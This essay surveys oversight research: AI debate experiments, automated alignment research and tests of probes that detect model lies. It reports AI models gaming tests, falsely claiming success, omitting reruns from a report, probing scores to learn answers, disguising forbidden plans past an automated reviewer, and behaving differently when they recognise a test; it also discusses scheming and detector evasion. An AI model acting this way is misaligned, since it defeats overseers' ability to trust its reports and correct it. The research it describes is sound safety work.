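Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct, and the judge can question the system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, so consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary use of AI.

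*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with one-sided argument, using 507 people and several AI judges. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, and around half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides or only one, and chose again. The AI judges did the same.

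| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |

The gain for individual people is statistically significant, but ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would also have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 90 members, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and isn't clearly better than a coin toss. The weighted votes did better, though they come from a reanalysis of individual judgements, not a separate experiment. More confident judgements were also more often right. In the debate and discussion groups combined,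 61% of all judgements after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

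*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of the mixed results with AI judges. A strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. With three of five pairs of models, debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With the other two, it made no difference. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing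 measurable.

Another approach replaces the contest with collaboration. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two systems that disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Since the experiment focused on questions where at least one of the two systems had started with the right answer, standard debate did about as well as a coin toss between them. But in the collaborative method, the judge will usually accept whatever the systems agree on, including a mistake they share because their errors are correlated. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the systems are broadly honest, which an overseer may want to check.

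Debate may be more valuable for training models than for settling single questions. When a weak judge decides which answers earn a reward, a model can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems this way. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge approved more and more of its answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The team had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

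### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail when the second system can't tell which half of an argument contains the error, as it always could in the million-step calculation. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

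Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 claims, each stating that some 270-digit number has exactly two prime factors. The conclusion follows only if all 100 are true. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one claim must be false, but can't factor the numbers to find out which. If only one is false, challenging a claim at random has a 1% chance of hitting it. The judge sees a critic who can't point to a mistake and may well side with the liar, who doesn't have to know where the flaw is either.

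Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by designing prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The prover splits its argument into claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every claim 99%. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is too low, because it doesn't know which claim is false. 100 claims that are each 99% likely don't establish a conclusion that needs all of them, because those probabilities are compatible with one of the claims always being false.

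However, the estimator could defeat a correct argument in the same way. The method therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. The argument about prime factors is unstable, because lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% can turn a certain conclusion into an impossible one. An argument that needs only 70 of its 100 claims to be true is more stable. At 99% each, one claim is false on average, and the chance that more than 30 are false is at most 1 in 31, however the claims are related. The guarantee also requires that the prover can work out whether each claim it splits the problem into is true.

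If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the conclusion even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. The method could reject a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters, though a proof checker may be able to verify the chain if its steps are mathematical. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. The result describes what ideal players could achieve, and experiments are still needed to test whether training produces players like them.

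### From test questions to research findings

All the debate experiments from 2026 described here used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. The shuffle test has the same limitation so far, since Paradise and colleagues tried it on languages they could already translate. Consistency checks on forecasts are closer to real use, because anyone can run them on events that haven't happened yet. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* would apply decomposition to scientific claims made by AI. It suggests splitting the evidence for a claim in several ways, in case one model's way of splitting it is biased, and proposes experiments in formal mathematics and biology.

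Research findings may also be harder to debate than test questions. One of the two answers to a test question is usually right, and the debaters have the information to show it. Two systems arguing about whether a new drug works may both lack the data needed to settle the question, and no judge can make up for the missing data.

In other cases the evidence exists and someone only has to point to it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs and left this out of its report, an opponent with access to the logs could have named the extra runs, and a judge could have confirmed them without understanding the training method. To measure how well debate works on real findings, researchers could debate claims that a project like SCORE is about to replicate, then compare the verdicts with the replication results. About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so a judge who guessed would be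 right about half the time.

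## Findings about AI alignment, where the outcome cannot safely be tested

Some claims about AI systems cannot be tested safely in a trial, as claims about a new drug can. For example, a company may want to know whether its next model would ever work against the people responsible for it. To settle this by observation, the company would have to put the model where it could do serious harm, and if the model misbehaved, the company would find out too late to prevent that harm.

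Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, cannot safely test the outcome they care about, so they measure stand-ins for it. They test whether models lie in made-up situations that encourage it, train small models to misbehave and study the results, and look for signs of deceit in a model's activations. Stand-ins can mislead, as they did with heart drugs in the 1980s that steadied patients' heartbeats but raised their death rate. A trial exposed that mistake, but developers may release a powerful AI system after measuring only stand-ins.

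### Why errors might survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without meaning to. They imagine a company whose AI agents do a growing share of its alignment research, with each generation helping to assess the next. The agents' work ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the research agents are not scheming either, so any errors are unintentional.

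The argument distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has none, though people may still judge it well, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of them because somebody must decide how far findings from each stand-in apply to the real case. For example, an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave may or may not be good evidence about a far more capable model that nobody trained that way.

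Scientists have often misjudged such questions and later corrected the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

People make these mistakes too, but the team thinks AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find, mainly because of how agents are trained. Developers reward agents for work that people approve of, which discourages the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose reviewers can spot 80 of every 100 errors an agent makes, and training removes 76 of those 80. The agent now makes 24 errors instead of 100, but reviewers can spot only four of them. Anyone who still expects reviewers to catch 80% of errors will think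 the work is nearly free of them.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer who noticed the file name would understand the problem at once, but might never think to look at it. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and some of it may rest on concepts that people can't understand.

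Some evidence suggests that models cut corners when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because code is easy to check. The prediction that errors become harder to find on fuzzy tasks is inherently difficult to test.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

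Even if every paper is sound, somebody has to combine their results. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes one time in three. An overseer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and the model passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, that probability falls to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a scheming model would pass every test if the theory were wrong. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 11. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would barely change that probability.

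The agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, the people who review the papers may share biases, and the whole field may share methods. Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others don't show up when an overseer compares papers two at a time. Similarly, when two fair coins are tossed, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

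An overseer could rely on a few key papers to keep the links manageable, but would then have to trust whoever chose those papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a small set of new experiments that capture what a large body of research has found. The set's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone. People would have less to check, but the new experiments could rely on an assumption shared by the whole body of research.

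### Automated researchers on problems with a score

AI agents have already done well at alignment research when somebody could score the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with help from only a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

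(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* is its accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and were free to invent methods, so the comparison wasn't even, but the gap is very large. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, used the label-free search for a "truth" direction to decide which of the weak model's answers to trust.

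The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Some changed their answer to a single question and learned the correct answer by checking whether the score rose. In a separate maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and some worked even on the harder questions set aside to test generalisation.

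Results on other datasets are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was within the noise. The team suspects its simple set-up partly explains this.

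For a second project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method earned no credit if it left any benchmark unimproved, and it was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

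The team held out a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untreated model on it for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

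Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

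The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed. The true number could be higher, because the same model ran the agents and confirmed suspected cases, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

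In both projects, people had decided what success meant before the agents started. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers and hid them, and Chen and colleagues had benchmarks for known failures. An attempt took hours at most, and a bad one did no harm. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The results are good reason to give such problems to agents, but agents have no benchmark for a failure that nobody has discovered yet.

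### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the rest. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote it and how it was reviewed. People usually combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this assumes that the suspect couldn't have invented such a story.

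The second kind of evaluation matters more as the first gets harder. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, and it can still be adequate if the manager has good reason to trust the programmer. Reasons to trust an AI system could come from reading its activations or studying how its behaviour generalises. Suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second, and success there is some evidence that it will do well on the third. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that nobody can confirm this without being able to grade the third level.

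Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism. Much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a fairly good record of judging experimental science. Experiments on AI models are also quick, and researchers can inspect and alter a model far more freely than a brain. Companies that want AI to do biology or business strategy have to solve similar evaluation problems, so they will probably invest heavily in solving them. The first goal is only to build an AI researcher as good as the best human experts, and its work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

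He worries most about conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future. People have to judge this work before they can test it, using only thought and argument, and their record there is much weaker. But he is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances. Such researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For instance, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to rediscover them.

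Carlsmith accepts that researchers may not get a second try after a mistaken safety assessment, and that the assessment is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. This task worries Bowkis and colleagues most. They and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from experiments before everything depends on that judgement.

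### Checking a lie detector

The claim that a probe can detect when a model lies is a good test of how well ordinary checks work on a safety finding. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research instructed a model to be either honest or dishonest, fed it factual statements as its own words, and trained a probe on its activations to distinguish the two instructions. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in a test set and falsely flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

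In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran the work and found an apparent error in the code that set the alarm threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. Reproduction works as well in AI alignment as in any other field, provided researchers share their code.

Null data can be used here too, but someone has to work out what else the probe might be detecting. Comparing the probe's results with those from random networks would show whether the signal depends on what the model has learned, but not whether the signal is dishonesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that many probes detect disobedience, because developers train models to be honest and a model that lies is usually also breaking a rule. To separate the two, the team asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and gave the probes a right answer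 in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]".

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on a Llama model, and on questions like this nearly all of them had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to give wrong answers that followed instructions higher honesty scores than right answers that disobeyed them. The one exception often ranked answers backwards on the other tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, and it separated right from wrong perfectly on this test and two similar ones. But on a different model, one of the older probes was also almost perfect on all three tests, and it still scored only 0.17 when that model was playing a character with false beliefs. So there are probably other shortcuts that nobody has identified, and a control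 can rule out only shortcuts that someone has thought of.

Fresh data are harder to get. A model is usually said to lie when it says something it believes to be false, so the tester has to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to give a wrong answer may have come to believe it, or may produce it as a reflex. A model told to play a Secret Service agent questioned by the president about a security breach may be writing fiction. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro added descriptions of its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline.

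Cooney and colleagues tried to fix this by training 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's success rates on lies and on honest answers. Apollo's type of probe had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the trained liars, barely better than guessing. Their own probe did somewhat better, falling from 0.81 to 0.65.

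An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the same reasoning had been used to identify the lies. This problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a statement is a lie requires already having a way to detect it. The lies that are hardest to detect therefore never get into the test. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that was very good at ranking prompted lies flagged only 9% of a small model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a larger model's. According to the paper, this isn't strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

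A probe with a high overall score can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive cases. That threshold would still produce about 10,000 false alarms per million neutral turns.

### Models that recognise a test

Even correctly labelled fresh data may not represent real use, because models can often distinguish tests from real use. Smith and colleagues gave several Google models prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. Most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author, it often answered "AI safety researcher"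 for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The questions themselves may have led the models to identify the tests, so these results don't prove that models notice every test without being asked.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests will measure its test behaviour more precisely but will not show how differently it behaves in real use. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals exposed the shortcut in the COVID-19 detectors. The equivalent check for such a model is real use, but the overseer hoped to make that use safe before it began.

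A model that recognizes it is being tested could also spoil the evaluation of a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might lie in obvious ways during the evaluation and in subtler ways afterwards. They know of no study of this possibility, and they suggest training models to evade detectors to see how much the detectors then miss.

Training that improves a model's test scores could make the problem worse if it teaches the model to recognize tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that increased signs of test awareness. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on a measure of test awareness, which is another proxy. In one of these experiments, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

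### Other analyses, reviewers and debate

A computer can build thousands of probes, so it is easy to try other specifications. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built 2,000, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer of the model and the words they read the activations from. Differences in the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while none of the other three choices explained more than 3%. The figure for the instructions was almost the same in a second, larger model. An overseer who wants to challenge a probe should therefore start with how its developers told the model to be dishonest.

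The same study shows the danger of choosing a probe after seeing the results. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten test sets, and a single probe chosen on separate examples reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set afterwards gave 0.797, which Natarajan and colleagues describe as a ceiling. They argue that developers could approach it by deciding in advance which kind of deception they fear most. But all 2,000 probes learned from models that had been told to be dishonest, so a shortcut created by that approach could affect all of them.

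Independent reviewers could have found the threshold error, and one who thought of disobedience could have proposed the experiment with the brackets. Reviewers would help much less in judging what a probe's failure on 13 specially trained models implies about a future model that learned to lie in some other way, because those who learned from the same research may all give the same wrong answer. To measure how much reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of alignment papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

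Debate has a similar limit. If one system claimed that a probe detects lies and its opponent replied that it detects disobedience, a judge could settle the matter by looking at the results for "(13)" and "[11]". But the debate may instead narrow to whether an experiment on one model is relevant to another, and experts disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods for splitting up a question have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilistic answers that share sources of error. Splitting the question would still help if people judged the parts better than the whole, but nobody has yet established that they do for this kind of research.

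How much this matters depends on how the overseer uses the probe. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one of several tools for finding misbehaviour and using it to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". A probe that detects disobedience rather than lying may still be useful for the first purpose, since disobedience is also worth investigating. The second purpose requires identifying lies that nobody can yet label, told by a model that may detect that it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues consider current detectors far from good enough for this.
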